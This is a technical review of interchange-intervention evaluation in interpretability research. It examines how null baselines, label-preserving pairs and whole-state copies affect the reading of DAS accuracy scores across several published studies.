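DAS can find and swap the subspace that holds the real variable. The patched answer then matches the researcher's prediction whenever the real and hypothesized variables agree on the source, so the wrong hypothesis has an IIA of 90%. A shuffled variable would score about 50%, and an untrained network might too, so the wrong hypothesis could beat both controls by about 40 points.

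Keeping only label-changing pairs doesn't help rule out the wrong hypothesis. If we draw base and source independently, the wrong hypothesis scores 91.7% on label-changing pairs and 88.5% on label-preserving ones. The subspace holds a variable that the network uses, so the intervention changes the answer when it should and usually leaves it unchanged otherwise.

Similarly, in the original DAS study's BERT experiment, a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of a word reached 0.96. This is less impressive beside the main hypothesis's 1.00, though it would look like strong support if compared only with the scores of about 0.50 for scrambled targets.

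To separate the two hypotheses in the colour example, the researcher needs sources whose first two objects are different but have the same colour. These make up only 10% of a random sample. The colour hypothesis predicts the wrong answer for all of them, so its IIA on these sources would fall from 90% to 0%, while the correct hypothesis would still score 100%.

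## How have published studies dealt with the problem?

To judge a published IIA, a reader needs to know what share of the pairs changes the label, what an intervention that does nothing would score, and which controls the researchers ran. Few papers give all of this, but a reader can often work out a missing figure from the description of the pairs or from another score in the same table.

### Hierarchical equality in the original DAS paper

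In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues give one table of scores for hierarchical equality and another for a language task. Each score is the best of three seeds. They balanced the counterfactual labels for hierarchical equality, but they don't report the share of label-changing pairs for either task. According to the captions, the scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, although the appendix also describes separate test pairs.

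For hierarchical equality, scoring on training pairs hardly matters, because the rotation has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, too few to memorise the 640,000 training pairs. The ranges below cover six combinations of network width and subspace size.

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| First relation only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
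| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

If the two relations are independent and each holds half the time, the 0.50 at layer 3 is what any of the trivial strategies described earlier would score, such as doing nothing or copying the whole state. Every possible swap would also score 0.50 if layer 3 holds only the network's final answer, because the patched network could then use only the base's answer and the source's answer. Those two answers give no information about the counterfactual label, so no rule based on them can beat 50%. For example, with BBCD as the base, the sources AACD and ABCC both have the answer False, but their counterfactual labels are False and True respectively.

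The layer 3 scores also give a clue to the missing label-changing share. Layer 3 feeds the output through a single linear step, so the choice between True and False depends on only one direction in the state. A subspace at right angles to that direction has no effect on the answer, and a search over 8 of 16 dimensions has plenty of room to find one. If doing nothing had scored 70%, DAS should have been able to reach about 70% at layer 3. It never got above 0.50 for the first relation, which suggests that at least half of the pairs change the label. (This is not conclusive, because DAS minimises a loss and doesn't maximise accuracy directly.)

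No trivial strategy can explain the 1.00 at layer 1, provided that the set contains some label-changing pairs. A perfect score means that all of those pairs passed, however many label-preserving pairs the set also contains. Some of the lower scores at layer 1 are also informative. For example, swapping a single direction in the narrower network scored 0.85 for the first relation. With a null score of 50%, this requires at least 70% accuracy on label-changing pairs.

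A different baseline can't explain the failure of the rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. The objects are random vectors, so an object taken from the source will almost never match the base's second object. The swap should make the first pair unequal, which changes the label whenever the pair was equal. If the pair was equal in half the bases, a swap that has no effect on the network's output scores 50% for this algorithm too. The rival's accuracy stays within five points of 50% at every layer.

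### A rival algorithm that scores 0.96

The language task is harder to interpret. In it, BERT decides whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in one word. Geiger and colleagues tested their main hypothesis, which has variables for word entailment and negation, as well as an algorithm with only the entailment variable and the rival that stores the identity of one word.

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
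|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment | 0.65–0.67 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Entailment only | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.88–0.93 |

The rival's scores of 0.88 to 0.96 may be inflated by pairs whose label stays the same after the swap. If only 12% of its pairs changed the label, an intervention that did nothing would score 0.88. The paper doesn't report the share of label-changing pairs, so we can't rule this out directly.

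The best available guide to the floor is a baseline in which the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the nearest swap of ordinary neurons. It scored 0.50 for the word-identity algorithm at all three layers. A swap that mostly leaves the network alone should score close to the null score, so the true floor is probably near 0.50. In that case, the rival must have passed at least 76% to 92% of its label-changing pairs. (The paper also has a baseline that searches over groups of neurons, but its nine scores are identical in the tables for the two tasks. At least one set is probably a copying error.)

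If most of the rival's score was genuine, BERT might really store word identities. In a further experiment, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had used to find the entailment variable at layer 9, then trained a second rotation to find word identity in half of that subspace's dimensions. The score was 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was really a "data structure" holding the identities of the two words. The same test on the equality network scored only 0.50 to 0.51, so the equality relation did not break down into identities.

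However, the way they built the pairs may weaken this conclusion. To avoid comparing unrelated words, they chose each new word to be more general or more specific than the word in the base's first sentence. They then put the new word pair into a sentence template to make the source. If the new pair keeps the base's first word, as the appendix seems to say, the source already contains the entailment relation that the rival algorithm predicts.

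For example, suppose the base compares "animal" with "organism". An animal is an organism but need not be a dog, so replacing "organism" with "dog" changes the answer from True to False. If the source compares "animal" with "dog", its entailment variable is also False, so copying only that variable gives the same result as copying the word's identity. Both hypotheses would then predict the same label on every pair, and a subspace that held no word identities could pass the test.

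A source that compares "poodle" with "dog" would distinguish the two hypotheses. A poodle is a dog, so the source's entailment variable is True, as in the base. Copying that variable should leave the answer unchanged, but copying the word "dog" should change it. Restricting the test to label-changing pairs would help only if the set contained sources like this one.

The small gap between 1.00 for entailment and 0.96 for word identity is not strong evidence either. At layer 9, the second rotation yielded a 128-dimensional subspace that scored 0.98 for word identity. A direct search for word identity, with the same number of dimensions at the same location, reached only 0.93, even though that subspace was among its options. The search therefore fell at least five points short of the best possible score, which is more than the four-point gap between the two hypotheses.

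### Inputs that the model answers wrongly

Most studies discard inputs that the network gets wrong, but Wu and colleagues also tested Alpaca on them. They collected 1,000 price-tag examples that Alpaca answered incorrectly and measured IIA for Left and Right Boundary, the algorithm with one variable for each price limit. The highest score across layers and token positions was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on correctly answered examples.

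They point out that 0.71 is far above the task accuracy, which is zero by design, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs but narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is not the floor for IIA. On a two-answer task, a wrong answer on the base matches the counterfactual label of every label-changing pair, so an intervention that does nothing passes all of those pairs and fails all the label-preserving ones:

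null score on wrongly answered bases = q

Keeping only label-changing pairs would raise the null score to 100% here, although it lowers the score to zero on an accurate network. The label-preserving pairs are the useful ones here because the swap can succeed on them only by correcting Alpaca's mistake.

Wu and colleagues don't give q for these examples. In their main experiment, random rotations scored about 0.50 for this algorithm, which suggests that q is about 0.5. If that also holds for the wrong answers, the null score is 0.50, and an IIA of 0.71 means that the swap corrected at least 42% of the label-preserving pairs. They also don't say whether the base, the source or both came from the set of wrong answers, but at q = 0.5 this doesn't affect the null score, because 1 − q is also 0.5.

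If the labels here are as uneven as in the main data, 0.71 is also only five points above the 66% you would get by always giving the most frequent label.

Their other result is better evidence that the mechanism is the same. Across layers and positions, the scores on wrong answers had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the main experiment. An intervention that did nothing would score the same everywhere, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. So something about the particular locations must have carried over to the inputs that Alpaca got wrong.

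### Different floors within one benchmark

The *MIB* benchmark fixes its base–source pairs in advance, so every method is tested on the same pairs. Because of its correctness filter, the null score equals the share of label-preserving pairs. Mueller and colleagues don't include a null score in their main results, but they describe the pairs in enough detail for us to estimate it.

In the multiple-choice task, the variables are the position and the letter of the right answer. Some sources change the position, some change the letters, and some change both. Sources that change only the letters leave the position variable the same, so the algorithm predicts no change when that variable is swapped. If the three kinds of source count equally, an intervention that does nothing scores 33% for the position variable. It scores about 0% for the letter variable, because all three kinds of source change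 the answer's letter.

In the addition task, the variable is the carry from the ones column. Half of the pairs are random, and about half of those change the carry. The other pairs are designed so that the output must change. The null score is therefore about 25%. One sentence in the paper describes the designed pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but the example that follows changes it.

For the RAVEL city facts, half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, so the null score is at least 50%. It is higher if the two cities sometimes share that attribute.

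The table shows average scores across layers for Llama-3.1 8B. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on label-changing pairs that is consistent with the DAS score.

| Variable | Null score (estimated) | Copy the whole state | DAS | Lowest label-changing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | About 0% | 77% | 94% | 94% |
| Position of the answer | 33% | 46% | 77% | 66% |
| Carry | 25% | 35% | 54% | 39% |
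| City's country | At least 50% | 47% | 58% | 16% or less |

In the raw DAS scores, the carry comes last, four points behind the country. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success for the carry in Llama and conclude that the city attributes can generally be localised. Compared with doing nothing, however, the carry result is the stronger of the two. (DAS may have done better at changing the country than 16%, if many of its failures were on prompts where the answer should have stayed the same.)

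The carry result also has a weakness. In the example of a designed pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's ordinary answer. An intervention can therefore get this pair right by copying the source's answer, without isolating the carry. If all the designed pairs work this way, copying the whole state could score about 50% overall. In Llama, copying the whole state scored 45% at its best layer, while DAS reached 65%.

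Mueller and colleagues describe the results for the carry in Gemma-2 2B as at chance, but their main text gives no figure for chance. The methods scored 35% to 44% at their best layers. These scores are above the null score but below what copying the source's answer could achieve, so whether they count as partial success depends on the baseline.

The main baseline for the variable-finding methods is the whole-state copy, and the main results include no random subspace. Another part of the benchmark tests methods for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, and it does include randomly chosen components.

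### Random heads and a sham task

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses interchange interventions to check the results of a new training method. The method repeatedly removes connections between a language model's components and trains a small add-on to restore the model's behaviour through the remaining connections. This leaves a much smaller set of connections that can still do the task.

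One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already studied how GPT-2 does this and described the roles of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. "Name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "subject-inhibition" heads make the name movers less likely to copy the name that appears twice.

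Senthil Kumar swapped the outputs of these heads between prompts and counted how often the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts. He compared the condensed model with the unmodified model and with a set of connections found in the unmodified model without retraining. Each score comes from three seeds, with 200 prompt pairs per seed.

| Swapped heads | Condensed model | Connections found without retraining | Unmodified model |
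|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sham hypothesis | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The random heads have no published role. The sham hypothesis applies the test to a different task, for which there is no published map of the heads. A patch that has little effect leaves the original answer in place instead of making the model guess, so these scores can fall far below the 0.50 that guessing between two names would give. Scores this close to zero imply that nearly all the pairs change the label, although the results don't include the exact share. The 0.930 therefore needs no correction for unearned credit from label-preserving pairs and can be read directly as accuracy on label-changing pairs.

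The name-mover scores are almost perfect in all three networks, so they can't show whether condensation made a difference. These heads write the answer to the output, so swapping them nearly copies the source's answer. The subject-inhibition heads act earlier, and their scores distinguish the networks much better. The study also mentions a coarser test on the whole set of connections, which gave uniformly high scores and serves only as a control.

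The random heads show that an arbitrary patch doesn't simply flip the answer between the two names. But patching the subject-inhibition heads might still flip it whatever the source contains, and the test has few, if any, label-preserving pairs that could reveal this.

Network size may also explain part of the condensed model's advantage, since fewer connections remain to compete with the patched heads. Senthil Kumar tried to control for this by cutting the other set of connections to the same size. In two of three seeds, it could no longer do the task. In the third, it still worked and scored 0.845 on the subject-inhibition test, compared with 0.965 for the condensed model.

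### High scores inside a bucket

Li and colleagues try to find the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. Their method is a relaxed version of the clique analysis from 2021. They search for large groups of inputs, called buckets, in which the swap succeeds in both directions for at least 98% of the pairs. Unlike the earlier analysis, their method doesn't require any of the successful pairs to change the label.

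This omission matters to different degrees in their three experiments. In the "(A and B) or C" task, the overall IIA for the final answer was about 78%. If A, B and C are each true half the time, an intervention that changed nothing would score 53%, and a swap that transferred only C would score 81%. The observed figure is close to the latter, which supports the researchers' view that the location holds C.

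Their method split the inputs into two buckets, and both had a high IIA. In the first bucket, "A and B" is always false, so the answer equals C and changes on about half of the pairs. A high score there is real evidence. In the second, "A and B" is always true, so the answer is always True. Every swap in that bucket is label-preserving, so an intervention that did nothing would score 100%.

The split still shows that the intervention was not null. Under a null intervention, the buckets would separate inputs with the answer True from those with the answer False, but the observed buckets follow the value of "A and B".

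The evidence is weaker for the experiment on cities. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B, but it reached an IIA of only 14.3% on unseen data. Their method then found two buckets of cities, one English-speaking and one Spanish-speaking, each with an IIA of about 98%. They concluded that the subspace captures a few coarse language groups but not language in general.

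A subspace that had no effect would produce much the same results. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", and so would an intervention that does nothing. Swaps between different languages would fail, and the largest buckets would belong to the most common languages. The 98% therefore shows only that the swap rarely changes the answer. The success rate on pairs of cities with different languages is needed to test whether the subspace holds any information about language.

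This problem affects the remaining experiment much less. Gemma-2 2B reads ten short statements about people and objects, then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that it finds the answer by storing the statement's position. In the method's results, the hypothesis works for the first three positions and the last one, but poorly for those in between. On inputs that a classifier selected by these four positions, the IIA was 90%. If the four positions are equally common, a quarter of the pairs share a position, so a swap that changes nothing would score 25%. The actual swap must then have succeeded on at least 87% of the label-changing pairs.

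### Three explanations for a pronoun

In most of these studies, the hypothesised algorithm gives the correct answer to the task. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) instead tests explanations for a model's mistakes. In a typical prompt, a technician uses "they", a customer uses "she", and the model has to fill in a pronoun for the technician. The model might use the pronoun given for the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she"), or follow a gender stereotype about technicians ("he").

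The researchers ran Boundless DAS for each explanation on six language models, using three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each dataset, two of the explanations agree about the source, which is meant to isolate the third. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. The main text gives no score for an unpatched model, a random subspace or shuffled labels.

The missing null score could be high. In all three example pairs in the paper, the base and the source are both about a technician, so the stereotypical pronoun is "he" in both, and swapping the stereotype should leave the prediction at "he". A patch that does nothing passes whenever the unpatched model outputs "he", so its score is how often the unpatched model outputs the stereotypical pronoun. The formula 1 − q doesn't apply because it assumes that the network normally outputs what the algorithm predicts.

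The same may be true of the recency explanation. The examples list the same recent pronoun for the base and the source. In two of them, that pronoun doesn't appear in the source text, so it's unclear how the researchers computed the label.

If these examples are typical, only the swaps for the technician's own pronoun should change the prediction. High scores for the other two explanations would then not support the researchers' conclusion that each subspace is "sufficient to flip predictions". Measuring the null score on the unpatched models would resolve this and would take little work.

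Trinley and colleagues ran one useful control, applying each learned rotation to all three datasets. In Gemma-2 9B, on the dataset meant to isolate recency, the recency rotation scored 0.99, while the rotations for the technician's own pronoun and for the stereotype scored 0.26 and 0.14. If the labels were the same in each case, at least one rotation must have had an effect, because an intervention that does nothing always gets the same score on a given dataset.

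Their headline result, that the three explanations together account for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour, is a similarity score, not an IIA. It compares the probabilities that a combined model predicts for the three pronouns with those the language model gives after a patch. This score also has a high floor. Using only the technician's own pronoun, which the researchers found contributes little, already gives a similarity of 70% to 98%.

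### What each study reports

In the table, "not reported" refers to the main text and the tables of results.

| Study | Pair design | Share of label-changing pairs | Floor reported | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, equality | Balanced labels | Not reported; probably at least half | Not reported | Rival algorithms, neuron swaps, untrained network |
| Geiger and colleagues, entailment | New words related to the base's word | Not reported | Not reported | Rival algorithms, neuron swaps |
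| Wu and colleagues, main test | Random prices and limits | Not reported | Random rotation, 0.50–0.60; most frequent label, 0.66 | Rival algorithms, untrained network, new prompts |
| Wu and colleagues, wrong answers | 1,000 wrongly answered examples | Not reported | Not reported | Correctly answered examples |
| Mueller and colleagues | Fixed pairs, correct answers only | Derivable; from about half to nearly all | Not reported | Whole-state copy, several rival methods |
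| Senthil Kumar | Swaps predicted to flip the answer | Not reported; nearly all, judging by the controls | Random heads, 0.01–0.04 | Sham hypothesis, unmodified model |
| Li and colleagues | All pairs of correctly answered inputs | Not reported; none in some buckets | Not reported | Classifier tested on unseen inputs |
| Trinley and colleagues | Two of three explanations agree on the source | Not reported | Not reported | Each rotation tested on all three datasets |

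## What should a learned subspace be compared with once every pair changes the output?

Using only label-changing pairs removes the credit for an intervention that does nothing, but there may still be an easy way to score well. If the counterfactual label is always the source's own answer, copying the source's whole state late in the network will make the patched network answer as it would on the source.

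In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the name-completion task described earlier, where the model should give the name that appears only once. In one experiment they looked for the place that holds this name, so a successful swap makes the model give the source's name. They intervened at the last word of the sentence, once by copying the whole state and once by swapping a subspace learned with DAS. Their layer numbers start at 0.

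| Layer | Copy the whole state | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 14% | 32% |
| 10 | 85% | 83% |
| 11 | 85% | 77% |

DAS scores 83% at layer 10, but copying the whole state scores 85% there without any training, so the DAS result is less impressive than it looks on its own. Comparing DAS with a small random subspace would not have shown this, because such a subspace carries over only a small share of the whole state's effect and would probably score close to zero.

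Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that a whole-state copy exactly reproduces the network's response to the source at two kinds of site. One is all positions of a layer together, provided the two inputs line up word for word. The other is the *readout*, the last layer's output at the last position. In their experiments, each model's median score for copies at the readout was between 93% and 97%, which is the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. At a single word in an earlier layer, the copy transfers only what passes through that site, so the experimenter has to measure its score.

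The whole-state copy is a useful reference because it involves no training and inserts a state that the network itself produced. At layer 9, DAS scored 32% and the whole-state copy only 14%, although we might expect a learned subspace to have a smaller effect because it is only part of that state.

### How can a part have a larger effect than the whole?

In the linear approximation used earlier, copying the whole state changes the log odds of the source's answer over the base's by w · Δ, and swapping one direction d changes them by (w · d)(d · Δ). Here Δ is still the difference between the two states, and w is still the gradient. For any full set of directions d₁, …, d_D at right angles to each other,

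w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + … + (w · d_D)(d_D · Δ)

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the total effect of the other parts is negative, meaning they push the output back towards the base's answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a state of two numbers. Let Δ = (1, 0), so the inputs differ only in the first number, and let w = (1, 1), so the output depends equally on both. The best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w, 22.5° from each.

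| What the experimenter swaps | Change in the state | Effect on the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to the best one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The variable's own direction is (1, 0), and swapping it has an effect of exactly 1. Swapping the best direction has a larger effect, but it also changes the second number by 0.354, although that number is the same in the base and the source. Swapping the remaining direction as well would change it back. The larger effect therefore does not show that the best direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

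Now suppose w = (0, 1), so the output does not depend on the number that differs between the inputs. Copying the whole state has no effect, but swapping the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and the output by 0.5. If the network favoured the base's answer by 0.4 on every pair, IIA would be 0% for the whole-state copy and 100% for this direction.

For a single pair, the possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w:

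largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

An angle of 45° gives the 1.207 above. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the readout, for which the formula gives 3.3. So a search could find a direction that outperforms the whole state by a wide margin.

### Why does DAS find these directions?

DAS minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network gives the counterfactual label a higher probability. Suppose the network gives its answer on the source a probability of 80%. Copying the whole state at the readout reproduces that 80%, for a loss of 0.22. A swap that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training favours it even though the network never gives its answer that high a probability without intervention.

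To test whether the loss causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions with different losses from the same random starting points. They used 90 tasks and fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. One alternative loss, a squared error, penalised any difference between the effect of the swap and the effect of replacing the whole input. At the readout, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input.

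In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction had a larger effect than the whole state. Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded the whole state in 1,096 of these, and their median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. For directions trained with squared error, the median distance from the whole-state effect was 3.0%. Since only the loss had changed, most of the excess must come from it.

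Inside the network, they compared the two interventions at 18,221 sites in six of the smaller models, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state copy at 16,489 of them. Most of this excess disappeared when the target for the squared error was the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Using the effect of the whole input as the target did not solve the problem here, because a single site usually produces only part of that effect.

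Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of a film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B has to sum up as "great" or "terrible". Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the review, while swapping the DAS direction there had 86%. When they kept the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, as they were in the base run, the effect of the DAS direction fell to 9%. The learned swap had worked mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb.

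Swapping a direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole state even when the direction isn't trained. The average difference between the two classes of input gives one direction, and the average gradient gives another. Across the sites, swapping the first had 0.88 times the total effect of copying the whole state, and swapping the second had 0.93 times that effect. Swapping the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect, as we would expect from the two-number example.

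Testing on held-out pairs does not remove the excess either, because a direction that pushes every input too far also pushes new inputs too far. On held-out RAVEL prompts, DAS exceeded the whole-state copy in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. The excess could also arise because the inputs differ in a second feature that works against the tested one and weakens the whole-state copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on grammatical tasks by changing only whether the subject was singular or plural, and DAS still exceeded the whole-state copy in all 84 cases.

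However, swapping a single direction does not always outperform swapping the whole state. When the name-completion task used twenty names, the best single direction did worse in every model, because no one direction could work for so many different answers. DAS did better than the whole state on the twenty-name task once it could swap 16 or more dimensions. Evidence from inside the network is also more limited than evidence from the readout, since most of it comes from models with at most a billion parameters and from swaps of one direction.

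These results change how we should read CausalGym's ranking of methods. In Pythia-6.9b, its average score for DAS is more than twice the score for copying the whole state. That gap shows that DAS found a way to change the output more strongly, which doesn't mean it found a better location. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code mixes up the word positions of the base and the source, which matters on 19 of its 29 tasks. When they corrected this in five of the smaller models, the score for the difference between class averages rose to 96–98% of the whole-state score, while DAS remained well above 100%.

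### What does accuracy hide?

IIA records only which answer the patched network scores higher, so it reveals only some of the cases where a learned direction shifts the output more than copying the whole state does. Suppose the network's log odds favour the base's answer by 4. If copying the whole state shifts the log odds towards the other answer by 3 and the learned direction shifts them by 5, only the learned direction succeeds. If the shifts are 8 and 24, both succeed and count equally in IIA.

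Tanyel and Ayvaz compared accuracies by counting how often the patched network preferred the source's answer to the base's. They did this for all the cases where DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state copy:

| | At the readout | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where DAS had a larger effect | 1,103 | 16,489 |
| DAS accuracy significantly higher | 555 | 8,800 |
| DAS accuracy significantly lower | 13 | 30 |
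| Both accuracies 100% | 317 | 322 |

At the 8,800 sites inside the network, the median accuracy was 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for copying the whole state. A reader who saw only the 0.33 might call it partial success, but it is about twice what the network's own state achieves. (These sites are the ones with a significant difference, so the gap at a typical site is smaller.)

When both methods get every pair right, accuracy cannot show whether one outperforms the other, even by a large margin, so the experimenter also needs the log odds.

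At the readout, ranking by accuracy would also favour cross-entropy, the loss that overshoots. Depending on the model, the median accuracy was 96–100% with cross-entropy and 86–94% with the squared error, although the squared-error directions stayed closer to the network's own effect. A preference for overshooting may also help to explain why Alpaca's best IIA on the price-tag task was higher than its task accuracy.

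### Is an effect beyond the whole state an illusion?

Swapping along a single direction sometimes changes the answer when swapping the whole state does not. Researchers disagree about whether such a direction is a mistake or a discovery. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call it an "interpretability illusion". The direction combines a *disconnected* part, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. The two-number example with w = (0, 1) has this structure.

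They tested the idea on the name-completion task. They swapped states between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, to try to make GPT-2 small give the wrong name. They did this at layer 8, in both the MLP and the residual stream. The *MLP* processes each word separately, and earlier work had found that it plays little part in this task. The *residual stream* is the running state that every layer reads from and adds to. The middle column gives the average share of the model's preference for the right name that the swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

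| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction, its effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. They concluded that the swap had opened a pathway that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

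In the reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They would read an IIA as low as 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also show that the test for illusions can wrongly classify a good direction as an illusion. In a three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues use as an illustration, one neuron clearly carries the signal, but removing the disconnected part of its direction eliminates 80% of its effect. If a strong case turned up, they would regard it as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network.

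The choice of baseline depends mainly on the claim the experimenter wants to support. If the claim is that GPT-2 uses the MLP to carry the order of the names, the relevant comparison is with swapping the whole MLP state, which did not help at all. The learned direction's own effect is enough evidence if the claim is only that someone could control the answer by editing the MLP. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often create states unlike any the network produces naturally. They similarly argue that whether this does harm depends on the claim.

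Comparing with the whole state cannot settle every case, though. The three-neuron network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second neuron plus the third. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the whole state also gives 5. The swap therefore has no larger effect than the full copy, even though the third neuron, which normally carries the signal, still holds the base's value.

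A direction that changes more answers than the whole state is not necessarily wrong, either. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as faithful, although it changed 74.8% of answers and the whole state only 54.8%. They cite its cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. In a later version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking a subspace by more than its effect on the output. Geiger is an author of both this version and the reply.

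### Pairs that defeat both trivial strategies

The counterfactual label in each pair should differ from both the base's answer and the source's answer, which can stop whole-state copying from being an easy solution. On an accurate network, leaving the base run unchanged then scores zero, and so does copying a state that already contains the source's final answer.

The sentences with reordered names have this property. One begins "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and the other "Then, John and Mary went to the store", and both continue "John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary" in both. If the model gets this answer by storing which position holds the repeated name, swapping only that stored position should make it output "John".

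Wu, Geiger and colleagues also used DAS to look for this position variable. A single learned direction scored 69% at layer 8, 45% at layer 9, 2% at layer 10 and 0% at layer 11. At layers 10 and 11, copying the whole state had scored 85% when the label was the source's own answer. The position test therefore points to the layers where the model computes which name to output, while the test that uses the source's answer as the label scores highest after that computation is finished.

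The algorithm alone determines which pairs qualify. When the algorithm sums three random digits and the swapped variable is the sum of the first two, 84% of random pairs qualify. For balanced hierarchical equality, a quarter of pairs qualify, those in which both relations differ. For the conjunction, only one of the 16 combinations of base and source qualifies, with (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source.

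On tasks with two answers, an intervention that always flips the answer still succeeds on every one of these pairs, so label-preserving pairs are needed as well. This also applies to the reordered names, because any disturbance that makes the model give the other name counts as a success.

Tasks with many possible answers can avoid the problem. In the *MIB* addition pair described earlier, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71, so the counterfactual label of 82 is also the source's answer. If the source were 11 + 72 instead, its answer would be 83, but the counterfactual label would still be 82. Leaving the state alone or copying the source's answer would then give the wrong output, and a random disturbance would rarely produce 82.

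On pairs like these, a learned subspace may legitimately beat the whole-state copy. In the handwritten equality network, for example, swapping the right four neurons from ABCC into BBCD gives the predicted answer, but copying all eight does not. The whole-state copy is a fair measure of the network's own effect only when the inputs differ only in the tested variable, or when the label is the source's own answer. When other variables differ as well, its score measures how well an intervention can do without separating them.
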